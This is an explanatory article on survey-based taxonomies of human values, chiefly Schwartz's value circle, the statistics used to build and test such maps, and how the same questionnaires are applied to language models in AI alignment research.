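# Survey-based maps of human values, and what they can and cannot do in place of a definition

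## What does it mean to map values instead of defining them?

Psychologists and political scientists study human values largely by asking people what matters to them and looking for patterns in the answers. Two results are especially well known. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, arranges ten basic values, among them security, power and benevolence, in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel plot countries on two axes, using answers from the World Values Survey (WVS), which has run in waves since 1981. The circle and the plot each rest on a value taxonomy, an ordered set of value categories whose relations researchers have tested on survey answers. A value map is a taxonomy drawn as a space in which people or countries have positions.

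Both maps now appear in research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 alignment papers from 2016 to 2024 and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. Yet 90% treated values as measurable, 82% used preferences as a proxy for them, and 91% named no particular group whose values the AI should follow. These percentages are uncertain because pairs of readers agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value, and the sample came from citations to four papers on training models with human feedback, a method that uses preferences as its data. But the gap between the 21% of papers that defined or described values and the 90% that treated them as measurable is wide enough that it would remain even if a fair number of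 papers were misread.

### What a definition would have to settle

Suppose a smoker buys a packet every morning but wishes she could stop. The purchase is evidence of a preference and the wish is evidence of something else, so we can't say whether she values cigarettes until a definition says what kind of thing a value is. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who in 2020 distinguished instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as different targets for an AI. An assistant that followed the smoker's instructions would order cigarettes if she asked, while one that served her interests might not.

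Alignment researchers often don't distinguish between these targets. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reports that the literature uses values, goals and preferences interchangeably, and proposes that values give rise to goals in a particular context and preferences rank the options based on both. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) defines values as "systematic preferences", so the smoker's steady buying could count as a value.

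A definition would also have to settle which of the things people care about count as values, since people care about revenge, rank and family honour as well as kindness. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that designers specify how values are structured and how they guide choice, without fixing their content. It also discusses tests for what counts as a value, such as whether it came out of grappling with a moral situation. A test like this already excludes some of what people care about, so someone has to justify it.

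Counting how many people hold each value cannot by itself determine which values, or whose, an AI should serve when people disagree. That requires a further premise, such as that the majority should prevail or that some values deserve no weight however many people hold them.

### What a taxonomy offers

Researchers who build a taxonomy of values start with a list of candidate values rather than a definition. They ask many people to rate each value, compute which ratings rise and fall together, and name the regions that appear on the resulting map. Survey results can prove their claims wrong, but can't show that a value such as tradition is worth prizing. For example, if people who prize tradition also prized novelty, the predicted opposition between the two would be wrong.

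Schwartz does define values, in *Basic Human Values*, as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He adds that values are beliefs tied to emotion, and that people use them as standards for judging actions, policies and each other. Values differ from attitudes because they hold across situations. Someone who values security does so at home, at work and when voting, whereas an attitude concerns one object, such as a plan for a new police station. In a short restatement, Schwartz (2022) emphasizes trade-offs, saying that most actions bear on several values at once and that the relative importance of those values guides what a person does.

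Schwartz says what kind of thing a value is, but he gives no rule for deciding what is worth valuing. His list puts power, which he describes as status, prestige and control or dominance over people and resources, on the same footing as benevolence. In *Psychology and Value*, Steinert (2023) distinguishes "value" in the singular, a quality that an object has or that someone attributes to it, from "values" in the plural, the goals and ideals that people consider important. Whether dominance has value is a question about the first, while most psychologists study the second.

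Schwartz gives a partial answer to the question of which things count. He derives the ten values from three requirements of human existence: the needs of biological organisms, the demands of coordinated social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. That would explain why the same values turn up everywhere, but it would not justify them. He also concedes that nobody can test definitively whether the list is complete. Researchers in 18 countries added items they thought might be missing, and no new basic value emerged. This result is reassuring, but it covers only the items that someone thought to add.

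Naming categories of values also doesn't settle which of them a particular case expresses. In *Whose Values?* (2025), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 1,079 people which of Schwartz's values they saw in social media posts. One post pointed out that not every disability is visible. Its raters all agreed that it expressed concern for the welfare of all people and did not express tradition, but they disagreed sharply about whether it expressed humility.

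### From Rokeach's list to Schwartz's surveys

Schwartz built on the theory of values that the American social psychologist Milton Rokeach published in 1973. Rokeach defined a value as an enduring belief that one way of behaving, or one end state of life, is preferable to its opposite. The Rokeach Value Survey lists 18 "terminal" values, such as freedom or a world at peace, and 18 "instrumental" ones, such as honesty or courage. Respondents rank each set by importance. Rokeach believed that everyone holds all 36 values but that people rank them differently.

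A ranking shows what a person puts first, but not whether pursuing one value tends to get in the way of another. Schwartz and his colleague Wolfgang Bilsky set out to explain this, starting from Rokeach's survey. Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025) describe how the surveys changed in *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*. Schwartz's own survey replaced ranking with rating, so that two values could tie. It also added items on power, tradition and nature, and a short explanation of each word, so that "freedom" was explained as freedom of action and thought. The later Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) replaced abstract words with short portraits, such as one of a man to whom being rich is important, and asks respondents how much each person is like them.

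Smallenbroek and colleagues show how a definition can shape a map of values. They wanted to sort the Rokeach items in a long-running Dutch survey into Schwartz's categories. Before running any statistics, they excluded cheerfulness because they considered it an emotion, and self-respect because they considered it an attitude. Their definition of "value" therefore ruled out both items before the analysis could place them on the map.

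### How answers become a picture

Two respondents may have identical priorities even if one rates everything 5 or 6 and the other rates everything 3 or 4. Researchers therefore often centre the data by subtracting each respondent's average rating from each of that respondent's ratings. Ratings of 6, 5, 6, 5 and of 4, 3, 4, 3 both become 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5.

The next step is to calculate correlations, which range from −1 to 1. A correlation is positive when people who score high on one item tend to score high on the other, negative when they tend to score low on the other, and near zero when neither pattern holds. Here is an invented example with four values from a longer questionnaire, each given a position on a plane.

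| | Excitement | Status | Tradition | Helping | Position (across, up) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 1 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 | (0, 4) |
| Status | 0.3 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.4 | (0, 0) |
| Tradition | −0.5 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | (7, −1) |
| Helping | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | (6, 4) |

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) produces positions of this kind. The program moves the points until strongly correlated items are close together and weakly or negatively correlated ones are far apart. In the example, the most correlated pair, excitement and status, is 4.0 units apart, and the least correlated, excitement and tradition, is 8.6 apart. The distances for the other four pairs, 5.1, 6.0, 7.1 and 7.2, also follow the order of their correlations. Analysts call any remaining mismatch between the distances and the correlations "stress". Stress is zero here in the version of MDS that uses only the order of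 the correlations, though this is easy to achieve with four points. With dozens of items on a flat page, some distortion is normal.

Principal component analysis (PCA) starts from the same table but finds axes. Each axis is a weighted sum of the answers, and the first is the sum that captures the most variation. For the invented table, the first axis contrasts excitement and status with tradition and helping, and accounts for about 46% of the variation. The second contrasts excitement and helping with status and tradition, and accounts for roughly another quarter. On the plane, the first axis is horizontal and the second is vertical.

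A researcher could just as well turn the axes by about 45 degrees, without moving the points, and name the diagonals "excitement against tradition" and "status against helping". *Networks of Emotion Concepts*, which uses MDS on words for feelings, states that the meaning of the dimensions is the experimenter's interpretation. Names such as "self-expression" therefore depend partly on the researcher's judgement, not on the correlations alone.

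Factor analysis gives output that looks much like PCA's but makes a bolder assumption, namely that something unobserved produces the answers. For a single factor it can be written

answer = baseline + loading × factor + noise.

The factor might be how much a person cares about tradition. The loading is how strongly answers to an item depend on that factor. The baseline, or intercept, is the expected answer from someone with an average level of the factor, where the average is set to zero.

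Reliability is the consistency of a measurement, over time or between items meant to measure the same thing. Cronbach's alpha is a common index of consistency between items. In its standardised form, for k items with an average correlation r, alpha is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so three items that correlate at 0.4 have an alpha of 0.67. A questionnaire is valid if its items measure what the researcher says they measure, and a highly reliable questionnaire can still be invalid.

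### When two groups can share a map

Suppose a survey asks how willing people are to sign a petition, and treats willingness as one sign of a wish for self-expression. If signing is harmless in one country but can get people fired in another, the answers may not be comparable. Measurement invariance is the condition that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in every group. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014) set out three levels of it in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*.

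Configural invariance requires the same items to belong to the same factors in every group compared. It fails if, where petitions are dangerous, signing one is unrelated to the other signs of self-expression and instead reflects, say, recklessness.

Metric invariance also requires the same loadings. If fear keeps nearly everyone from signing petitions, a person who cares intensely about self-expression may answer almost the same way as one who does not. The item is still related to self-expression in the right direction, but only weakly. When loadings match, researchers can compare relationships, such as whether schooling is equally strongly associated with self-expression in both countries.

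Comparing averages requires scalar invariance, which adds the condition that the baseline be the same in both countries. Suppose the loading is 1 in both, but the baseline on a five-point scale is 3 where signing is safe and 2 where it is not. Two people with the same wish for self-expression, half a point above average, then answer 3.5 and 2.5. An analyst who compares the national averages will conclude that people in the second country care less about self-expression, even though the countries differ only in how risky it is to sign.

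Some methodologists find exact equality of loadings and baselines too strict and accept small differences. Under either standard, it matters whether a claim is about value structure or value hierarchy. Cieciuch and colleagues define structure as which values go together and which conflict, and hierarchy as how important each value is to a person. Two countries can share a structure even if their average scores are not comparable.

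### Putting a questionnaire to a language model

To survey a language model, a researcher puts an item into a prompt, the text that the model receives, and asks for a number in return. For the personality items in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), researchers asked the model to rate from 1 to 5 how well a statement "describes you" and told it that there are no correct answers. They gave each of 344 items to each of 25 models 30 times and collected about 258,000 answers.

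Giving a model the same prompt 30 times shows how its answers vary, but it is not equivalent to surveying 30 people. Suppose the model gives the answer "4" a probability of 55%, "5" a probability of 35% and "3" a probability of 10%. A setting called temperature controls how the program picks among them. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely answer, so every run returns 4. At temperature one it picks according to the probabilities, and the average over many runs is close to 4.25.

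Correlating survey items requires respondents whose answers differ. One model at temperature zero gives one answer per item, which leaves a single row of answers and nothing to correlate. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) treated each of 56 models as one respondent, counting different sizes from the same family separately, and they acknowledge that what counts as an individual among models remains unsettled. In *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe the alternative of treating one model as a population. Researchers do this with persona prompts, which instruct the model to answer as a described person (a retired farmer, a student in Lagos), and can generate hundreds of respondents from a single system.

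A survey can treat a language model as one respondent or as a crowd of personas, and neither choice is obviously right. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and in English. Answers were consistent enough across repeats to identify the model, which favours treating it as an individual. But profiles also varied with the language, so it is unclear whether the Chinese and English answers belong to one respondent or two. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found that demographic personas shifted the questionnaire answers of eight open-source models in human-like ways, but did not change the probabilities the models gave to various value-laden replies to everyday queries. Personas may therefore differ from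 one another only when answering questionnaires.

A model can get a good reliability score just by leaning towards one end of the scale. Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models on pairs of opposed items, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". People who agree with one tend to reject the other, but models that agreed more with one kind also tended to agree more with the other. They attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to this lean, compared with 9–16% in people. Alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96 on questionnaires with few or no reversed items, but the consistency almost disappeared where half the items were reversed. Their tests covered personality and risk-taking, so the figures may not apply to values. Centring would remove a lean that adds the same amount to every answer, but it can recover nothing from a model that gives the same answer to every item, as five of the 56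 did.

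## How does the Schwartz circle of values work?

To derive the circle, Schwartz starts from three requirements: bodily needs, social coordination and group survival. To meet them together, people have to talk about the goals involved, so they name those goals. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994), Schwartz treats values as these named goals and derives ten of them. Conformity, for example, comes from the requirements of coordination and group survival, because people who act on every impulse hurt one another. Self-direction comes from the organism's need for mastery and from the independence that dealing with other people requires.

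| Value | Goal | Requirement behind it | Higher-order value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Body, coordination | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Body | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Body | On the border |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Coordination, group | Self-enhancement |
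| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Coordination, group | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | All three | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Group | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Coordination, group | Conservation |
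| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one deals with often | All three | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Body, group | Self-transcendence |

The rows follow the order of the circle, so universalism in the bottom row is next to self-direction in the top row. Tradition and conformity share a wedge because Schwartz thinks both essentially mean putting what others expect ahead of oneself. Tradition is further from the centre.

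The ten values are only loosely derived from the three requirements, which don't fix the number at ten. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, explains that the ten also cover the categories he found in earlier theories, in questionnaires from different cultures, and in religious and philosophical discussions. On his account, universalism also needs an extra condition, since it emerges only when people deal with outsiders, see that groups depend on each other and notice that natural resources are scarce.

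### Conflict and compatibility

Someone who works every weekend for a promotion has less time for a friend who needs help, but the work may bring her higher status and more authority. Because pursuing achievement tends to interfere with benevolence and to serve power, Schwartz places achievement next to power and across the circle from benevolence.

Schwartz gives a reason for placing each pair of neighbouring values together. Stimulation and hedonism both involve pleasant excitement, hedonism and achievement both centre on one's own satisfaction, and achievement and power both concern superiority and esteem. The connection between power and security is less obvious. Schwartz's reason is that controlling relationships and resources is one way of dealing with threats. Without this link, the ten values would form an arc rather than a circle.

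The higher-order values form two opposing pairs. Openness to change, which favours independence and novelty, is opposite conservation, which favours order, self-restraint and preserving customs. Self-enhancement, the pursuit of one's own success and dominance, is opposite self-transcendence, concern for the welfare of others. Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement.

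Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, adds two contrasts that cut the circle along its diagonals. Some values focus on outcomes for oneself and others on outcomes for society. Some express a wish to grow and others a wish to protect oneself. Each higher-order value combines one side of each contrast:

| | Growth | Self-protection |
|---|---|---|
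| Personal focus | Openness to change | Self-enhancement |
| Social focus | Self-transcendence | Conservation |

Higher-order values opposite each other on the circle differ in both respects, while neighbours share one. Turning the axes of the two oppositions by 45 degrees gives the two contrasts.

### The first tests

Schwartz's 1992 study covered 36 samples from 20 countries. Respondents rated the importance of 56 items on a scale from 7 (of supreme importance) down to 0 (not important), with −1 for anything opposed to their values. By 1994 he had 97 samples from 44 countries, including the original 36, with a total of 25,863 people. School teachers or university students made up 83 of the 97 samples.

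For each sample, Schwartz used multidimensional scaling to map the 56 items, then tried to divide the map into ten regions, one for each value. He counted a region if he had assigned at least 70% of the items in it to that value beforehand.

The map that averaged the first 36 samples matched the theory perfectly, but averaging removes cultural differences along with noise. Schwartz had moved tradition outside conformity after seeing that the data contradicted an earlier version of the theory, so the match was not an independent test of that placement.

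The 97 separate maps were messier. All ten values had their own regions in 29% of samples. The most common result, in 39%, was eight separate regions and two values that intermixed. In 84% of samples, every value either had its own region or shared one with a neighbour, as one would expect if neighbouring values blend into each other. The broad oppositions were much more consistent. Openness to change opposed conservation in 96 of the 97 samples, and self-enhancement opposed self-transcendence in 94.

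Schwartz also counted how many swaps of neighbouring regions it would take to turn each sample's order into the predicted one. For example, if hedonism lay between stimulation and self-direction, one swap would correct the order. The median was 1.7 swaps, and ten samples needed none. All but one sample needed fewer than seven, and a random order would need so few less than 5% of the time. The match was somewhat better in Western samples than in those from the Far East and South America.

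The researchers who drew the boundaries knew where the theory predicted they would fall, which probably made the fit look a little better than it was. This is less likely to have produced the two broad oppositions found in nearly every sample, and later researchers have tested the fit with stricter statistics.

Schwartz had an eleventh candidate, spirituality, which covered items such as inner harmony and meaning in life. He left it out because it formed a distinct region in only 42% of samples, even after he relaxed the criterion. Conformity formed its own region in only 60% of samples, but in all the others it shared a region with a neighbouring value. Schwartz's list therefore contains values that people in most places tell apart. It leaves out values that shape life in some cultures but not in others, even if they matter a great deal to the people who hold them.

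### From ten values to nineteen

In 2012 Schwartz and his colleagues divided the circle into 19 values and tested the result on 6,059 people in 15 samples from 10 countries. They found that respondents distinguished all 19, and that the values fell largely in the predicted order around the circle.

| Original value | Values in the 2012 list |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thought; action |
| Power | Dominance over people; control of resources |
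| Security | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | Following rules; not upsetting other people |
| Benevolence | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Concern for equality and justice; tolerance; nature |
| Stimulation, hedonism, achievement, tradition | One value each, as before |
| None | Humility; face |

Each of the six split values had covered more than one goal. A driver who never breaks the speed limit may be willing to offend people, and someone who gives money to protect forests may be intolerant of foreigners. A single score for conformity or universalism hides these differences.

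Humility and face are newer values drawn from the borders between older ones. Humility means recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things. The 1992 survey had treated "humble" and "accepting my portion in life" as tradition items. Face means gaining security and power by maintaining one's public image and avoiding humiliation. In the 1994 data, the item "preserving my public image" fell in the power region in 62% of samples and in a neighbouring region in another 36%, so it did not fit power very well. Schwartz now places face between self-enhancement and conservation, and humility between conservation and self-transcendence.

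Schwartz could revise the number of values without contradicting his earlier work. In 1994 he had already described the boundaries between values as "conceptually convenient decisions", because he thought neighbouring motives differed by degrees. By 2021 he was telling researchers that they could divide the circle into as many or as few categories as they found useful. The theory's main claim is about the order of the values. Finding tolerance next to dominance on most maps would seriously undermine that claim, but researchers can count tolerance and care for nature as one value or two without affecting it.

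People's scores depend on where researchers draw the boundaries between groups of values. *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults* counts hedonism as openness to change, face as self-enhancement and humility as conservation, although Schwartz puts all three on borders. A man who scores 0.5 on self-direction, 0.1 on stimulation and 1.2 on hedonism, for example, would have an openness score of 0.6 if researchers averaged all three, but 0.3 if they left out hedonism.

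### From answers to a value profile

Most recent work on the 19 values uses the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR). Respondents read 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each value, and rate each from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). For universalism–nature, *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* gives the example "It is important to her to care for nature".

Schwartz wants respondents to start with the portrait and compare it with themselves. Someone who starts with herself has dozens of her own characteristics in mind, and when she doesn't find them in the portrait, she may overlook the value she shares with the person in it.

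A value's score is the average of the ratings on its items. Ratings of 6, 5 and 4 on the three nature portraits give a score of 5. To get a score for universalism as one of the original ten values, a researcher averages the ratings on all nine portraits for nature, tolerance and concern. Some versions number the answers in the opposite direction. According to GESIS, a German social science institute that documents survey scales, 1 means "very much like me" on the 21-item version that the European Social Survey uses. An analyst who wants high scores to mean high importance has to subtract each of those ratings from 7.

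Shorter versions are less reliable. Schwartz reports an average Cronbach's alpha of 0.57 for the ten values on the 21-item version and 0.77 on the PVQ-RR. With two items per value, an alpha of 0.57 means the items correlate at only about 0.4. This low correlation is partly deliberate. For example, the items for power cover both wealth and authority. Two nearly identical items about wealth would raise alpha but leave out authority.

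### What centring keeps and what it discards

To centre the scores, the analyst subtracts each respondent's average from their score on each value. A respondent who scores 6, 5, 5 and 4 on four values and one who scores 4, 3, 3 and 2 both get priorities of +1, 0, 0 and −1. With a full questionnaire, the average covers all the items. Schwartz corrects scores this way because he thinks trade-offs between values guide what people do.

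Centring also changes the correlations between values. If each value has equal weight in the average, a person's ten centred scores add to zero, so when one goes up, others must come down. Centring ten unrelated, equally variable values would make every pair correlate at −1/9, or about −0.11. A mildly negative correlation between two centred values is therefore poor evidence that they conflict.

Centring could itself create the circle. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, checked this by running multidimensional scaling on raw and centred ratings from six samples. The circle appeared either way, so centring does not produce it. When they forced the ten values onto a perfect circle, the centred ratings fitted it better than the raw ones in every sample, so centring does make the circle rounder.

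A more serious problem is that centring removes each person's average. The respondent with the lower scores may use the scale cautiously, or she may care less about all four values. Borg and Bardi suggest that a high average can mean that values guide a person's life more strongly. Among 54,673 adults in 29 European countries, people's average rating correlated at 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life. The correlation between self-direction and a sense of direction was 0.23 with raw scores but 0.11 with centred ones.

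A habit of agreeing could account for some of this, since people who say yes to most portraits may also say yes to flattering descriptions of their own lives. Borg and Bardi object to centring routinely, but they do not settle whether researchers should do it. It seems reasonable to centre when the question is about priorities, and to keep the average when it is about how much people care about values at all.

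### The wave around the circle

Rokeach found that 21 of his 36 values were related to people's attitudes towards Black people and their readiness for contact with them, but he had no framework for organising the list. The circle provides one. If an outside variable, such as age or religiosity, correlates most strongly with one value, its correlations with the other values should fall steadily in both directions around the circle to a low point on the far side.

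Schwartz and his colleague Lilach Sagiv asked 151 Jewish teachers in Israel how ready they were for social contact with Israeli Arabs. They expected readiness to have the highest correlation with universalism, which includes tolerance of people who live differently, and the lowest with tradition, because contact exposes people to rival customs. They expected little correlation with power and achievement, since few Arabs competed with Jews for success in work and education.

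The table shows the correlations Schwartz reports from that study, alongside three sets from his proposal for the European Social Survey. The change seeking scale measures how much people look for new sensations. All the correlations correct for how respondents use the rating scale.

| Value | Readiness for contact (Israel, 151 people) | Age (Italy, 5,867) | Religiosity (Israel, 200) | Change seeking (South Africa, 3,210) |
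|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 0.40 | 0.13 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| Self-direction | 0.32 | −0.16 | −0.16 | 0.17 |
| Stimulation | 0.12 | −0.29 | −0.08 | 0.37 |
| Hedonism | 0.10 | −0.35 | −0.21 | 0.26 |
| Achievement | 0.12 | −0.24 | −0.19 | 0.17 |
| Power | 0.05 | −0.07 | −0.14 | 0.06 |
| Security | −0.31 | 0.24 | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| Tradition | −0.41 | 0.26 | 0.48 | −0.25 |
| Conformity | −0.19 | 0.23 | 0.17 | −0.20 |
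| Benevolence | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.26 |

The peak and the low point for readiness for contact are where Schwartz and Sagiv predicted, and the only break in the wave is that achievement is 0.02 higher than hedonism. The correlations with age rise and fall without a break. The correlations with religiosity have one break, at stimulation, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. For change seeking, benevolence is lower than both its neighbours, which is harder to attribute to chance in a sample of 3,210.

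Simple geometry explains why such waves appear. Suppose each person has a position (x, y) on the map and each value lies at some angle θ on the circle. A person's score on a value is then

score = x cos θ + y sin θ + noise.

Take an outside variable whose covariance (an unstandardised correlation) is a with x, b with y and zero with the noise. Its covariance with the value is

a cos θ + b sin θ.

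As θ goes round the circle, this expression traces a single smooth wave that peaks in the direction of the point (a, b). So if the values form a circle, most outside variables that correlate with them at all will produce a wave, and finding one adds little further support. Researchers learn more when they predict where the peak and the low point will be, as Schwartz and Sagiv did.

Breaks in the wave can also be informative, because they may mean that a variable is tied to something specific in one value. Schwartz takes them as a sign that several motives are at work. He expected change seeking to correlate negatively with benevolence because the scale also picks up self-indulgence, which fits badly with concern for others. If nobody gives such a reason beforehand, an appeal to several motives could excuse almost any departure from the predicted pattern.

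## How well does the Schwartz circle describe people?

Schwartz's early tests depended partly on where researchers drew the lines between regions of a map. The largest test of the 19-value circle, Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), relied less on judgement. It used answers to the 57-item PVQ-RR from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, collected with 32 language versions. Most samples consisted of people who were easy to reach, and in twelve groups the average age was under 23, so the samples don't represent whole populations.

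When Schwartz and Cieciuch pooled the groups with equal weight, multidimensional scaling put all 19 values in the predicted order. When they merged the 19 into the original ten, those were also in the predicted order. Luck is a very unlikely explanation, since ten values can go round a circle in 181,440 orders, even if rotations and mirror images count as the same. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, warn that multidimensional scaling is biased towards circular pictures. That bias could make a map rounder than the data justify, but it could not sort the values into the order Schwartz predicted. Earlier maps had supported that order for nearly thirty years by 2021, so the result is a successful replication rather than the confirmation of a new prediction.

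Schwartz and Cieciuch also compared each group's map with the pooled one. They rotated the two into the best alignment and calculated Tucker's phi for each dimension. If a value has coordinate x on one map and y on the other, then

phi = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²),

which equals 1 when one set of coordinates is a positive multiple of the other. They counted anything above 0.90 as a match and anything below 0.85 as a clear mismatch. On the horizontal dimension, personal against social focus, all 49 groups matched. On the vertical dimension, growth against self-protection, 40 matched, while Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly did not.

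Fifteen of the 19 values had a Cronbach's alpha above 0.60 in at least 41 groups. Achievement exceeded 0.60 in 27 groups, personal security in 16 and humility in only four. Yet humility appeared where the theory places it, between conservation and self-transcendence. Pooling tens of thousands of answers cancels much of the noise in an unreliable score. A questionnaire can therefore place a value accurately on the circle but measure poorly how much any one respondent cares about it.

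The fit also depends on the questionnaire. Schwartz and Cieciuch cite a similar analysis of 53 samples of teachers who had answered Schwartz's older survey, which used abstract words. The samples' maps had an average congruence of only 0.525 with their common map, compared with 0.953 for the ten values on the PVQ-RR. People's values probably don't differ enough between the two sets of samples to explain this gap, so a poor fit in a particular country may reflect the questions as well as the people.

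Newer evidence from China broadly supports the circle. For *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the PVQ-RR to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60. The four higher-order values opposed each other as predicted, but some narrower values were out of place. Dependability, which the theory places beside caring, appeared on the opposite side of the map, between self-enhancement and conservation. Both kinds of security lay close to universalism. Wang and colleagues suggest that in a Confucian culture a person must be trustworthy to succeed, and that people see their own safety as part of everyone's. Both explanations are plausible, but they proposed them after seeing the results.

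The map for Chinese people in their fifties barely resembled the overall one, with a phi of 0.48 on the second dimension. Wang and colleagues mention the Cultural Revolution as a possible reason, but this group had only 91 members. Small samples had produced poor fits in China before. Heim, Steinmetz and colleagues (2018), in *The circular structure of values*, found that five of six earlier Chinese samples fitted the circle rather poorly, but that a new sample of 10,652 university students did fit it.

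### Does the circle exist inside one person?

All these maps come from comparing people with each other, whereas Schwartz's theory is about conflicts that each person faces. A pattern across people may not hold within each person. For example, fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. Similarly, people who prize achievement might care less about benevolence even if no one has to trade one for the other.

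If the theory holds for individuals, a person's ratings should rise to a peak on one side of the circle and fall to a low point on the other. Borg, Bardi and Schwartz (2017), in *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?*, tested this with unfolding, a method that places people and values on the same plane so that each person is nearest to the values they rate highest. Their five samples included university students in Iran and a representative sample of the British public. In every sample the values formed a clear circle, largely in the predicted order, and the model represented most individuals well.

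Another study of individuals, by Gollan and Witte, found that the circle fitted more than 70% of European respondents quite well (cited in Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz, 2018, *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*). It fitted less well in Southern and Eastern Europe.

Some of this agreement may arise because nearly everyone rates benevolence high and power low, which alone gives most profiles a high side and a low side. A questionnaire answered once also can't show that a person feels torn when two values conflict. Still, these studies rule out the possibility that the circle appears only in averages over large groups.

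### Where the circle flattens

The weak second dimension in Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines is part of a wider pattern. Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries Still Remains an Ellipse*, measured this pattern in 98 samples from 33 countries, using the 21-item questionnaire in the European Social Survey. For each sample, they estimated how much of the variation in answers came from a habit of giving similar ratings to everything, how much from the contrast between social and personal focus, and how much from the contrast between growth and self-protection.

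| Source of variation | Smallest share | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| Similar ratings for everything | 12% (Belgium, 2006) | 32% (Turkey, 2008) |
| Social against personal focus | 10% (Turkey, 2008) | 29% (Slovakia, 2008) |
| Growth against self-protection | 2% (Turkey, 2008) | 22% (Austria, 2002) |

With 21 items, an axis that accounts for less than about 4.8% of the variation carries less information than an average item. The growth–protection axis accounted for less than 5% of the variation in nine samples, from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine. Its share correlated at 0.76 with a development index combining income, insecure work, women's seats in parliament, broadband and research jobs.

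Turkey is the most extreme case, but careless or cautious answering could explain much of its result, because Turkish respondents had the strongest habit of giving similar ratings to everything and both contrasts were weak there. That explanation fits Slovakia less well, because in 2008 it had the strongest social–personal contrast of all 98 samples and almost no growth–protection contrast. Alternatively, the growth–protection contrast may exist in such countries but involve different items. Strack and Dobewall's method would miss it, because they fixed the role of each item in advance, based on the pooled European data.

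To see what a weak axis does to the circle, give each person a position (x, y), where x runs from social to personal focus and y from self-protection to growth. Let Vx and Vy be the amounts by which people vary on each, and suppose that x and y are unrelated. Openness to change combines personal focus with growth, and self-enhancement combines personal focus with self-protection. Leaving noise aside, their correlation is

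(Vx − Vy) / (Vx + Vy).

The correlation between openness and self-transcendence, which share growth, is equal in size and opposite in sign to the correlation between openness and self-enhancement. When the two axes have equal variance, the map is round and neighbouring higher-order values are uncorrelated. If the stronger axis accounts for 29% of the variance, as in Slovakia, and the weaker one for 5%, openness has a correlation of 0.71 with self-enhancement and −0.71 with self-transcendence. In such a country, people who value freedom tend to value power and success too, and to put less weight on other people's welfare. Opposite higher-order values have a correlation of −1 regardless of the variances.

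The theory can tolerate a good deal of flattening, because a flattened circle is an ellipse, which preserves the order of the values. But if the circle flattens to a line, values from the upper and lower halves overlap and nobody can read their order any more.

Steinmetz and colleagues reached a similar result by a different method. They collected 318 tables of correlations between the ten values, from 88 studies with 251,239 respondents in 65 countries, and sorted them into eight clusters by pattern. They tested each cluster against a mathematical model of a circle. Three clusters, with 151 of the tables, fitted both the model and Schwartz's order well. Two clusters, with 79 tables, clearly failed. In both, openness and self-enhancement values bunched on one side and conservation and self-transcendence values on the other, much as the formula predicts when Vy is small. The other three clusters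 gave mixed results. In one, all ten values fell within half of the circle, probably because respondents tended to rate everything alike.

One of the two failing clusters consists almost entirely of European Social Survey samples, most of them from Eastern Europe, so it overlaps heavily with the data that Strack and Dobewall used and doesn't independently confirm their findings. The other cluster comes from all over the world and includes seven of the eight African tables. Region alone doesn't explain the failures, since Eastern European samples from outside the European Social Survey were common in a cluster that came closer to the predicted order.

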